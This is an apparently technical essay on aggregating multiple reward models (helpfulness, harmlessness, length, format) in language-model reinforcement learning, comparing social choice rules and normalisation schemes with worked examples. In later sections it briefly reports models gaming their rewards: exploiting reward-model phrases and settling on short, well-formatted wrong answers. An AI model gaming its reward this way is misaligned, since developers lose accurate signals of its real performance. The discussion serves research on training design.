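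But the payment rule assumes a common scale. Sun and colleagues require each group's rewards to be non-negative and to either have a maximum of 1 or sum to 1, and they rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 in their experiments. This stops a group from multiplying its reward by a thousand, but when the maximum is set to 1, every group's favourite response counts equally, even if one group has far more at stake. They also subtract payments directly from rewards, which treats a point of reward as worth the same amount of money to every group.

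Calculating the exact payments takes an extra training run for each group, although the company can approximate them with saved versions of the model or shorter runs. The method also requires the objective to be a sum, so it doesn't apply to the Nash product or max-min.

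## What each rule assumes and which response it picks

The rules for combining rewards differ in which information they use from the scores. A weighted sum compares score gaps between responses across rewards, max-min compares score levels across rewards, and the Borda count uses only each reward's ranking of the responses. Social choice theorists have worked out which rules are possible with each kind of information, and the best-known result for scores like those of reward models is an impossibility theorem.

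### Sen's theorem

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's theorem from rankings to scores that nobody can compare from one voter to another. With rewards in place of voters and at least three responses, his theorem says that no rule can meet Arrow's four conditions together with a fifth:

1. The rule ranks all the responses without cycles, whatever their scores.
2. It follows the rewards whenever they all agree on the order of two responses.
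3. The order of two responses depends only on their own scores (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
4. No single reward always decides.
5. Shifting or rescaling any one reward, by its own constant and its own positive factor, leaves the overall ranking unchanged.

The fifth condition fits reward models well, because preference labels leave each reward's constant and factor open.

The proof shows that the third and fifth conditions together make the size of a gap useless. In the wasps' nest example, response A scores 6 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and B scores 3 and 2. Divide every helpfulness score by 300 and add 2.99. A now scores 3.01 for helpfulness and B scores 3.00, but by the fifth condition their overall order can't change. The same trick works for any new scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ that keep A ahead. If the old scores are $r_A$ and $r_B$, we multiply by $a$ and add $b$,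 where

$$a = \frac{s_A - s_B}{r_A - r_B}, \qquad b = s_B - a\,r_B.$$

This changes C's score too, but by the third condition C's score can't affect the order of A and B. So a lead of three points must count the same as a lead of a hundredth of a point. Only the rankings matter, and Arrow's theorem applies again. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) sets out this algebra in full. Sen also commented that having cardinal scores alone seems not to solve the problem (quoted in Baccelli, 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*).

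The theorem can apply even if real rewards don't produce every conceivable pattern of scores. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004), in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, prove that it still holds under many restrictions, roughly as long as enough sets of three options can receive any scores, and these sets overlap so that they link the other options together. That seems easy to satisfy with thousands of possible responses to a prompt.

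Forcing every reward into the same interval doesn't make the rewards comparable either. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) stress this in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, where they assume that everyone reports utilities between the same two limits. A score of 0.5 can still mean quite different things in two reward models that both return numbers from 0 to 1.

### What each rule adds or gives up

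A shift and a factor can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order, but they can't change the relative spacing of three scores. On any scale, B lies 40% of the way from the least to the most helpful of the three responses, and 67% of the way from the least to the most harmless. Normalization by range uses these percentages, which are comparable across rewards even though the scores aren't. But they depend on the other responses, so a rule that uses them breaks the third condition.

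A fixed zero point also helps, because only the scale factor is then arbitrary. B is three times as helpful as C and two thirds as harmless whatever the factor, so its Nash product is twice as large. Baccelli notes that when all scores are positive and their zero points are meaningful, product rules meet the first four conditions without any comparison of units or levels. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the Nash product as a rule that relaxes independence by letting the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark outcome. The difference doesn't matter to a developer, because someone has to choose the benchmark either way.

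| Rule | What the scores must provide | Which of the first four conditions fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Comparable units | None |
| Max-min, leximin | Comparable levels | None |
| Nash product | A meaningful zero for each reward | None, if the zeros are fixed |
| Log-sigmoid sum | A meaningful zero and a meaningful unit for each reward | None, if both are fixed |
| Dividing by range or standard deviation | Relative gaps within each reward | Independence |
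| Borda count | Each reward's ranking | Independence |
| Pareto front | Each reward's ranking | A complete ranking |
| Harmlessness always decides | The harmlessness ranking | No single reward decides |

The assumptions in the table don't always determine a single rule. Comparable levels support max-min, but they equally support maximising the highest score, which picks A in the wasps' nest example. Hall and colleagues reach max-min by adding an equity condition, under which moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse. This condition is attractive when applied to people, but it's harder to see why helpfulness and harmlessness should have a claim to equal treatment.

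If both units and levels were comparable, the choice would narrow a lot. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem for three or more people, who correspond here to rewards. If a rule treats the rewards alike, prefers an option that scores higher on some reward and lower on none, ignores rewards on which two options tie, and doesn't always favour inequality, it must be either leximin or a sum. The sum rule may still rank one option above another when their sums are equal. Requiring that tiny changes in the scores never cause large changes in the ranking leaves only the sum. Without the condition about ignoring tied rewards, blends are also possible, such as the average of the mean score and the lowest score, which picks B.

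None of this establishes whether two rewards are comparable. Caradonna and Raines note that critics often make this complaint about the whole approach, which takes the comparisons as given and derives the rules they allow. Weights fitted to people's choices between whole responses are some evidence that the rewards have comparable units, but not that they have comparable levels.

### The three answers under each rule

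Of the answers about the wasps' nest, A is bold and includes the dangerous method, B is balanced, and C, with scores of 1 and 3, is cautious. The raw weighted sum can pick any of them, depending on the multiplier. The table shows the other rules for a developer who must choose one answer and ignores the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Fallbacks and references are listed with the helpfulness value first.

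| Rule | A, bold | B, balanced | C, cautious | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by range, then add | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 | B |
| Divide by standard deviation, then add | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.07 | B |
| Nash product, fallback (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | B |
| Nash product, fallback (0, −3) | 18 | 15 | 6 | A |
| Nash product, fallback (−6, 0) | 0 | 18 | 21 | C |
| Log-sigmoid sum, reference (0, 0) | 50% | 84% | 70% | B |
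| The same, harmlessness × 0.01 | 49.9% | 48.1% | 37.1% | A |
| Lowest raw score | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| The same, harmlessness × 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | C |
| The same, harmlessness + 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Equal fractions, fallback (0, 0) | 0% | 50% | 17% | B |
| Borda count | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Pareto front | Stays | Stays | Stays | None |

The range rule first subtracts each reward's lowest score, and the standard deviation rule first subtracts each reward's mean. The log-sigmoid rows show the chance that an answer beats the reference on both rewards, which ranks the answers the same way as the sum of the logarithms. The equal-fractions row shows the smaller of each answer's two shares of the best available gain.

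B wins often, but this is weak evidence that B is the right answer. Several of the rules favor balanced responses by design, and under some of them another response wins after a change of scale or zero point that preference data can't rule out.

### A bad answer changes the winner

Normalizing by range and normalizing by standard deviation both pick B. Both methods count one point of harmlessness as about 1.65 points of helpfulness, and B wins whenever this rate is between 1.5 and 2. But the rate these methods produce depends on which answers are in the set.

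Suppose the model also writes answer D, a garbled text that mentions the dangerous method without explaining it. D scores −3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, so it is worse than C on both counts. Alternatively, suppose the model writes answer E, which is useless and more dangerous than A, scoring 0 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. The table shows how many helpfulness points one harmlessness point is worth.

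| Answers in the set | Rate, range | Rate, standard deviation | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.67 | 1.65 | B |
| A, B, C, D | 3.00 | 2.52 | C |
| A, B, C, E | 1.20 | 1.19 | A |

Adding D makes both rules switch from the balanced answer to the cautious one. D is so unhelpful that it stretches the helpfulness scale from 5 points to 9, so each point counts for less. The three-point gap between A and B and the two-point gap between B and C therefore both carry less weight.

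E has the opposite effect, which is more worrying. It stretches the harmlessness scale, so each point of harmlessness counts for less and the answer with the dangerous method wins. A model that happened to write one very dangerous answer to this prompt would be rewarded most for the bold answer, even though A, B and C haven't changed.

Hall and colleagues give a similar example, in which two options tie under range normalization until somebody changes the scores of a third. In their view, an agent or a designer could manipulate the outcome through an option that nobody intends to choose. In language model training, the outcome can also change by chance, because the options are whatever responses the model happened to sample.

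Many social choice theorists are nevertheless willing to drop independence. Baccelli quotes a survey that calls this possibly the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem, since it seems to avoid comparing people's welfare. He argues that dropping independence lets these comparisons back in, because the "irrelevant" alternatives then set the scale for making them. Range normalization, for instance, compares people by how far each option lies between their own worst and best options.

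The debate is then about how to measure each reward model's scale. With range normalization, only an answer that sets a new best or worst score can affect the rate. Adding an answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness would leave that rate at 1.67, but would move the standard deviation rate from 1.65 to 1.67. A developer could also measure the ranges once, on a fixed set of answers, and reuse them. D and E would then have no effect, but the rule would be a weighted sum whose weights come from that set. This seems better than letting the weights depend on each new sample, provided there is a reason for choosing that set.

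### Where the zero points lie

D and E don't affect which answer the Nash product picks unless one of them is the fallback. But the Nash product can pick any of the three answers, depending on the fallback.

With a fallback of (0, 0), the bold answer is no safer than the fallback, so its product is zero however helpful it is. B beats the fallback on both rewards, so its product is positive and it wins.

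If the fallback is a more dangerous answer, at (0, −3), the bold answer, A, gains 3 points of safety over it and B gains 5. But A's helpfulness gain is twice B's, which outweighs B's advantage in safety. The more dangerous fallback therefore makes A's dangerous method acceptable.

With a fallback of (−6, 0), the three answers gain 12, 9 and 7 in helpfulness. These gains differ much less in proportion than before. C's harmlessness gain is still one and a half times B's, so C, the cautious answer, wins. In general, lowering the zero point of one reward shrinks the proportional differences between answers on that reward and gives the other reward more influence.

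If the policy can mix answers, and we multiply its average gains, the result for the second fallback changes a little. Let $q$ be the share of A and $1-q$ the share of B. The product is

$$(3 + 3q)(5 - 2q) = 15 + 9q - 6q^2,$$

which is largest at $q = 0.75$. The model gives the bold answer three times out of four and the balanced answer otherwise, for a product of 18.4 instead of 18. With the other two fallbacks, mixing doesn't improve on the single best answer.

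Adding a large constant to every score, as Zhong and colleagues do, makes the Nash product rank responses almost as a plain sum would. With 100 added to both rewards, the products are 10,600 for A, 10,506 for B and 10,403 for C, so the rule picks A, the bold answer.

The log-sigmoid sum picks the same answers as the Nash product when each of these three fallbacks is used as its reference. The result is close at (0, −3), where A has a 95.0% chance of beating the reference on both rewards and B has a 94.6% chance.

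Unlike the Nash product, the log-sigmoid sum also depends on the rewards' units. Multiplying harmlessness by 0.01 gives each answer about a 50% chance of beating the reference on harmlessness. The answers then score almost the same on harmlessness, so the bold one wins on helpfulness. But with a reference of (0, 0), B wins for any multiplier above about 0.05, whereas a raw sum picks B only in a narrow range.

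That tolerance is less reassuring if both rewards shrink. Multiplying both by 0.1 also makes A win, even though their ratio stays the same. The smaller rewards lie closer to the reference, where the log-sigmoid curve is almost straight, so the rule behaves like a plain sum. A weighted sum would pick the same response before and after this change because it needs only an exchange rate between the rewards. The log-sigmoid rule also needs a meaningful unit for each reward.

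### When one reward is always lowest

Raw max-min picks the balanced answer because B's lower score, 2 for harmlessness, beats C's 1 for helpfulness and A's 0 for harmlessness.

Suppose a developer retrains the harmlessness model with less consistent labellers and its scores shrink to 40% of their former size. B now scores 0.8 for harmlessness, below C's 1 for helpfulness, so the cautious answer wins. The same happens with any positive multiplier below 0.5.

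Adding 6 to every harmlessness score is enough to make the bold answer win, because helpfulness becomes the lower score for B and C, and A scores 6 on both rewards. Subtracting 2 instead makes the cautious answer win.

Under the rule of equal fractions, adding D or E doesn't change the result while the fallback stays at (0, 0), since neither sets a new best score. Moving the fallback to (0, −3) does change the result. A and B then tie, because each has 50% of the best possible gain on its weaker reward.

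### Rankings and thresholds

The Borda count ties all three answers because the helpfulness ranking is the reverse of the harmlessness ranking. A gets two points for helpfulness and none for harmlessness, C gets the opposite, and B gets one for each. Advantages computed from these totals would all be zero, so they would not push the model to be bolder, more balanced or more cautious on this prompt.

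Adding D, the garbled answer, breaks this tie as well, even though this rule uses only ranks. B and C each gain two points because they rank above D on both rewards. A, the bold answer, ranks above D only on helpfulness, so it gains one point and falls behind.

The Pareto front contains A, B and C but not D, since each of the three beats each of the others on at least one reward. B stays on the front even if the policy can mix A and C, because a mixture as helpful as B averages only 1.8 for harmlessness. Adding or removing D doesn't affect how the three compare.

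If harmlessness always decides, the rule picks C. Nobody would accept such a rule if the voters were people, but a developer might well say that safety comes first. However, a flat refusal scoring 3.01 for harmlessness would then beat C, however unhelpful it was. Someone also has to choose which reward is the dictator, and Bordes and colleagues remark that even this choice in some sense requires a comparison.

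Head-count rules assume less, since they need only one meaningful threshold per reward. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, they prefer the option that leaves the fewest people below the threshold, and one person, chosen in advance, breaks ties. The encyclopedia describes them as less compelling than max-min or a sum because they ignore how far below the threshold anyone falls.

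With thresholds of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, only the balanced answer passes both. With thresholds of 5 and 0, only the bold answer passes, and with 1 and 3, only the cautious answer passes. A developer can at least read some answers near each threshold and judge whether they are acceptable, which is easier than deciding how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth.

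## How reward scales move during training

Measuring each reward's spread once, on a fixed set of answers, prevents a stray bad answer from changing the rewards' relative weights. But after a few hundred training steps, the model's answers may be nothing like those in the set. The developer can keep the original measurements or continue updating them, and the choice affects what the model learns.

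### Why the scales drift

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which shifts the curve without changing its width:

$$N(\mu,\ \sigma^2) \;\longrightarrow\; N\!\left(\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta},\ \sigma^2\right)$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the mean rises by 8 points, or four standard deviations. About three in 100,000 responses from the reference policy score that high, so the reward model's training data probably contained hardly any responses like these, and the model's scores for them are not much better than guesses.

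During training, higher scores may stop meaning better responses, which researchers call over-optimisation. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that training rewards kept rising long after most of the improvement on benchmarks was over. Using several criteria doesn't prevent this. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Curriculum RL* a model that learned to write stories from a judge with a fixed list of criteria. Its training reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve.

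Over-optimisation changes a reward's spread as well as its mean. If one response in a group contains a phrase that earns ten undeserved points, the spread increases. Once every response contains the phrase, the spread shrinks again, but the mean is ten points higher than before.

A reward with a ceiling loses its spread as the model approaches that ceiling, even when training goes well. A pass-fail reward with pass rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at a 50% pass rate and 0.1 at 99%. When Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with their method, the standard deviation of the length reward fell nearly to zero. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that the spread of the reward collapsed quickly on easy maths problems but stayed high throughout training on hard ones.

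Rewards in the same run also level off at different times. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) trained a model to identify plants, pets, cars and aircraft, and found that the format reward levelled off early. They worry that such a reward then dominates the total. In a plain sum it should instead have little effect, because GRPO subtracts any reward that all responses share.

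Finally, a developer may retrain a reward model partway through training to cover the new responses. The retrained model scores responses in a new unit, since the labellers' consistency and the training settings have probably changed.

### Dividing by the current spread

If the developer divides a reward by its current standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ at training step $t$, a weight of $w$ becomes

$$w_{\text{real}}(t) = \frac{w}{\sigma(t)}.$$

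A pass-fail reward's effective weight rises about fivefold as the pass rate goes from 50% to 99%, even if the developer changes no settings. A one-point gain in this reward can then offset a loss about five times as large as before in any reward whose spread has stayed the same.

The rise is smaller when the developer measures the spread separately for each prompt, because small groups of responses rarely contain a failure. With 16 responses and a 99% pass rate, 85% of groups have no failures and contribute nothing. A group with one failure has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.1 across all responses. Averaged over all groups, the weight rises about 1.9-fold with 16 responses and 3.4-fold with 64.

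A changing weight doesn't always mean a changing goal. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO with a single pass-fail reward does pursue a fixed goal. With large groups, it maximises the average over prompts of

$$h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the same factor that dividing by the standard deviation introduces. Raising the pass rate from 99% to 100% therefore counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

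Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this goal to the plain pass rate. They add that the choice may not matter much, since a sufficiently flexible model that always passes is best under either goal.

That reassurance doesn't hold when two rewards conflict. If a developer standardises two pass-fail rewards separately for each prompt and adds them, training maximises the sum of their arcsine scores. Suppose one policy passes 90% of the time on both accuracy and safety, and another passes 75% of the time on accuracy and 99% on safety, with the same rates on every prompt. The first policy has the higher total pass rate, 180 points to 174, but the second has the higher total arcsine score, 5.04 to 5.00. Training therefore favours the second policy, even though its pass rate is 15 points lower on accuracy and only 9 points higher on safety.

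Learned rewards are harder, because their spread doesn't depend only on their average. Always scoring 1 gives the same average as scoring 0 half the time and 2 the other half, but a very different standard deviation. Training can then go round in a circle. Suppose helpfulness keeps a standard deviation of 1, both rewards have equal weights, and training goes like this:

1. Harmlessness has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a point of it is worth two points of helpfulness. The model gives up 1.5 points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness.
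2. The spread of harmlessness grows to 2 while its average stays the same, so a point is now worth only half a point of helpfulness.
3. The model gives up the point of harmlessness for one point of helpfulness.

After both trades, harmlessness is back where it started and helpfulness is half a point lower. The two trades can't both be improvements under any fixed goal that rises with both averages. Gustafsson's objection to normalizing moral theories within each decision relies on the same kind of change in the exchange rate.

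### What live scaling helps and harms

Live scaling keeps training going on prompts where a reward has nearly reached its ceiling. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) measures how far the ideal policy lies from the starting policy. For a raw pass-fail reward with pass rate $p$ and a large $\beta$, this distance is about $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which is 25 times as large at a 50% pass rate as at 99%. Standardising the reward makes the distance about $1/(2\beta^2)$ at every pass rate. According to *BNPO* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation can also make updates less noisy when a reward varies a lot.

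Live scaling is also current practice. *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026) describes using four rewards, for text, formulas, tables and structure, to train a model to read documents. The training combines the rewards in the same three steps as GDPO.

But dividing by a small spread can make training unstable. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, removing the division by the standard deviation helped on easy problems, where the spread had collapsed, and made little difference on hard ones. Subtracting each prompt's mean but dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by each prompt's own. With several rewards, using the batch's standard deviation also gives every prompt in the batch the same exchange rate between rewards, though it doesn't reduce the fivefold rise.

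Live scaling can also affect what the model ends up learning. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to state the probability of outcomes that depend partly on chance. Models trained with GRPO became extremely overconfident, and removing the division by the standard deviation restored calibration.

A secondary goal such as brevity can gain influence as the model gets better at the main goal. *Learning When to Think* (2026) examines a reward for correct answers that shrinks slightly with every word of reasoning. When some answers to a prompt are wrong, correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards. Once all the answers are correct, only the tiny differences due to length remain, and GRPO enlarges them by dividing by the rewards' standard deviation. As the model improves, it learns only brevity from more and more prompts. The paper drops the division, so these differences stay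 small.

### Freezing the scale

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, propose measuring each reward model's scale once and using that measurement throughout training. They scored Anthropic's published comparisons of helpful and harmless answers with five reward models and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores.

| Reward model built on | Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
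|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | −0.03 | 4.53 | 78.9% |
| Baichuan 2, 13 billion | 2.02 | 2.70 | 86.8% |
| Baichuan 2, 33 billion | 0.57 | 2.60 | 91.7% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | −0.98 | 3.13 | 93.4% |
| Baichuan 2, 177 billion | 6.70 | 2.84 | 95.0% |

The least accurate model has the widest spread of rewards, so it would probably have the most influence in a plain sum. Dividing each model's rewards by its frozen standard deviation corrects this without later changing how much the rewards count relative to each other. But Yan and colleagues didn't train a policy with these scales, and their standard deviations also include the arbitrary differences between prompts.

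*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the second problem when it evaluates trained models. For each prompt, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the reference policy's responses. Doing this during training would give each prompt its own exchange rate, which would stay fixed as the policy learned.

A developer could also replace each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. Quantiles are unaffected by any distortion of the scale that preserves the order of the scores, but they respond less to further gains as the policy improves. If the reference scores follow a bell curve, going from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises the quantile by 34 percentage points, while going from three standard deviations above the mean to four raises it by only 0.13. Once a reward has improved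 a lot, improving it further therefore adds almost nothing to the combined reward, even if the responses could still get much better.

In 2019, in early work on training language models from human preferences, OpenAI researchers rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. After retraining a reward model, a developer can score the same responses again and rescale the new model so that its scores have the same mean and variance as before. This doesn't guarantee that the old and new models agree on kinds of responses the reference policy never writes.

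### Running averages and PopArt

As a compromise, the developer can keep a running average of the scale, for example by combining 1% of each batch's measurement with 99% of the old average. The scale then follows training with a delay of roughly a hundred steps.

PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, did this for game-playing agents, whose scores can grow enormously as they improve. These agents use a network to predict future rewards, and a sudden change of scale would make all its predictions wrong. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer whenever the scale changes. If the network's output is $n$ and its prediction is $\sigma n + \mu$, then after the mean and standard deviation change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the output has to become

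$$n' = \frac{\sigma n + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

GRPO has no value network, so it would need only the running average. The average keeps the scale steadier when groups are small, but if a reward's spread collapses permanently, its weight eventually rises as much as it would without the average.

### Rewards that vary on only a few prompts

Standardising for each prompt leaves another imbalance, which *Make Sparse Rewards Count* measures. Its authors add up the squares of a reward's advantages over a batch and call the result the reward's energy. In a group of $G$ responses, the squares add up to $G-1$ if the reward varies and to zero if it doesn't. For a batch of $B$ prompts, the energy is therefore

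$$E = B\,d\,(G-1),$$

where $d$ is the share of prompts on which the reward varies. A reward that varies on a tenth of the prompts has a tenth of the energy of one that varies on all of them.

If a pass-fail reward has the same pass rate $p$ on every prompt and the model samples $G$ responses per prompt, the expected share of prompts with both passing and failing responses is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With four responses per prompt, this share is 87.5% at a 50% pass rate and 3.9% at 99%, so as the model learns to pass, the reward differs between responses on far fewer prompts.

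The proposed correction, Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA), multiplies each reward's advantages by $\sqrt{d_{\max}/d}$, where $d$ is that reward's share and $d_{\max}$ is the largest share among the rewards. The square root makes the energies equal, and a cap of 5 prevents a reward that almost never varies from getting a very large weight. A second version enlarges only the positive advantages, so that a correct but overlong answer doesn't receive a larger penalty.

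The tests on maths problems rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. With a DeepSeek model of 7 billion parameters, GDPO needed 142 training steps to keep 99% of answers within the limit, and the two versions of DARA needed 50 and 56. These are the results on new problems after 50 steps:

| Method | Correct | Too long | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.7% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
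| GDPO | 57.5% | 6.8% | 56.5% |
| DARA, all advantages | 56.0% | 1.1% | 55.8% |
| DARA, positive advantages only | 58.3% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

Enlarging all the advantages made the model obey the length limit sooner but also made it somewhat less accurate. Enlarging only the positive ones did better than GDPO on every measure here, though it was slightly less accurate on a Qwen model. In the tool-calling tests, DARA learned the format in 14 to 15 steps and GDPO took 19, but after 100 steps their average scores differed by less than a point.

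DARA's changing weight seems to help a little more than just emphasising length. On a smaller DeepSeek model, giving length a constant weight of 5 lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and the share of overlong answers from 4.2% to 3.1%.

### The opposite correction

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward less weight as its average nears the maximum. The method standardises each reward for each prompt, then multiplies it by $(1-s)^\gamma$. Here $s$ is the batch average of the reward, rescaled so that the lowest possible reward is 0 and the highest is 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction.

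This can reverse what the model learns from a response. Suppose an answer has an advantage of 1.5 for format and −1 for correctness, so GDPO makes it more likely. If the format reward has reached 90% of its maximum and the correctness reward 40%, any $\gamma$ above 0.23 makes the answer less likely.

With this method, accuracy on maths tests was higher than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but in 10 of them more answers were too long. In a separate experiment that rewarded short answers, a DeepSeek model averaged 49.9% accuracy and 856 tokens per answer with $\gamma = 0.75$, compared with 42.6% and 487 tokens with GDPO. A rival method that also changes the weights during training reached 47.4% with answers of almost the same length as the new method's. The 2.5-point difference between these two methods is not much larger than the variation between runs.

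Suppose one pass-fail reward's pass rate rises from 50% to 99% while another's stays at 50%, with 16 responses per prompt and equally hard prompts. The table shows how much the first reward's influence on training changes relative to the second's under each of the two corrections.

| Scaling rule | Change in influence |
|---|---|
| Frozen standard deviation | × 1 |
| Current standard deviation of the batch | × 5.0 |
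| Current standard deviation for each prompt | × 1.9 |
| The same, with DARA on all advantages | × 5.0 |
| The same, with $(1-s)^{0.25}$ | × 0.7 |
| The same, with $(1-s)^{0.75}$ | × 0.1 |

DARA and the stronger version of the opposite correction differ by a factor of about fifty, yet researchers tested both on accuracy and length and reported improvements. The DARA paper emphasises faster compliance with the length limit, while the other paper emphasises higher accuracy. A developer may want something like DARA if the last 1% of failures are dangerous answers, but the opposite correction makes more sense if they are missing format tags. The spread of a reward doesn't show which kind of failure remains.

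Learned reward models narrow the choice of method. The method of Wang, Chen and colleagues needs a known minimum and maximum for each reward, which a Bradley-Terry reward doesn't have. DARA needs no limits, but it would have almost nothing to correct, because every learned reward would vary at least slightly between responses on nearly every prompt.

### Moving the goal on purpose

Motwani and colleagues argue that a fixed goal is part of the problem, because a policy eventually learns to exploit it. Their method starts with one criterion for good writing and adds another every 100 steps. Each new criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the other half equally, so the first criterion's weight falls from 100% to 50%, then 25%, then 17%.

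Another method scores each response by the share of the other responses in its group that it beats, as judged by a frozen copy of the starting model. These shares always average one half, so the reward can't reach a ceiling as the writing improves. A model trained this way was still improving after 1,000 steps. On a fiction test, it won 73.9% of comparisons with the starting model, while a model trained with fixed criteria won 57.5%. Human judges preferred its writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

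This is good evidence that changing the objective during training can help, but the developer decided in advance when and how far the weights would move. When the weights depend on the current spread of each reward, they change without anyone choosing the timing or size of the changes.

### Freezing the exchange rate but not the step size

The strongest reason to keep updating the scale during training is that it limits the damage from an exploit. Suppose 15 responses in a group score 0 and one scores 10 by exploiting the reward model. That response's advantage is 9.4 with a frozen standard deviation of 1 but 3.75 with the group's own standard deviation, and it would still be 3.75 if the exploit scored 1,000. A developer using frozen scales can get similar protection by capping scores a few standard deviations above the frozen mean.

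Much of the other benefit of live scaling is steadier updates, which the developer can get while keeping the rewards' values relative to each other fixed. The developer can divide each reward by its frozen standard deviation, apply the weights, add the results, and subtract each prompt's mean. Dividing this total by its current standard deviation over the batch then changes only the size of the update. If all the rewards are close to their ceilings, the developer can skip this last division, as *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* did on easy problems.

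Fixing the scales in advance seems the better default when the developer has measured an exchange rate between the rewards or chosen one deliberately. In *MO-GRPO*'s translation test, fixed scales did almost as well as scales recomputed during training, but the experiment was short and covered only one task. Over a long run, the frozen spread will describe responses that the model no longer writes. The developer can then measure the spread again on current responses and compare the model's behavior under the old and new exchange rates before adopting the new one.

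## Whether the chosen weights produce the intended priorities

Once the rewards share a stable scale, their weights specify how much each reward should count relative to the others. If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5, brevity should count half as much. However, a model trained with these weights may not have the priorities its developer intended.

### Turning down the length reward

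Liu and colleagues tested this on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. They again rewarded correct maths answers and answers within 4,000 tokens, but kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, hoping the model would put correctness first. These are the results on AIME, using GDPO, which standardises each reward before adding, and ordinary GRPO:

| Length weight | Correct, GDPO | Too long, GDPO | Too long, GRPO |
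|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 4.9% |

Halving the weight hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95% of answers stayed within the limit.

Liu and colleagues think this happens because the length reward is much easier to raise. When they trained a smaller DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Even when two rewards have the same range and weight, training will raise the easier one first.

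But the weights may have worked as specified. Before training, the model got 55.4% of the problems right, and 85.6% of its answers were too long. Training with equal weights lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and raised the share of answers within the length limit by 85 points. Together, these changes increase a weighted sum of the two rewards at any length weight above about 0.03.

Suppose long reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer on a problem from 50% to 60%. The long answer earns 0.6 on average and the short one earns 0.5 plus the length weight, so the short one earns more whenever the weight is above 0.1. Cutting the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 changes which answer earns more only on problems where long reasoning raises the chance of success by 50 to 75 percentage points, which are probably rare. A developer who would rarely give up a correct answer for a short one needs a weight well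 below 0.5.

### Stuck on the easy rewards

Training sometimes reaches a result that no choice of weights would justify. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weights to rewards for accuracy, format and length, all between 0 and 1. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The table shows average test scores for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

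| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Weights that follow recent changes in each reward | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

The third row beats the second on all three rewards, so the second is worse under any positive weights. The second run did worse because training got stuck. Neither mismatched ranges nor a faulty reward explains the result, since the rewards had the same range and each measured something useful.

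A wrong answer that is short and well formatted earns two of the three points. As the model settles on such answers, correct ones become rare. If all problems are equally hard and the model samples a group of eight answers for each, 9% of groups contain no correct answer at 25.8% accuracy, and 47% contain none at 9.0%. Those groups provide no training signal about correctness. *SAW* (2026) adds that the remaining variation in rewards the model has already mastered can obscure the signal from the others.

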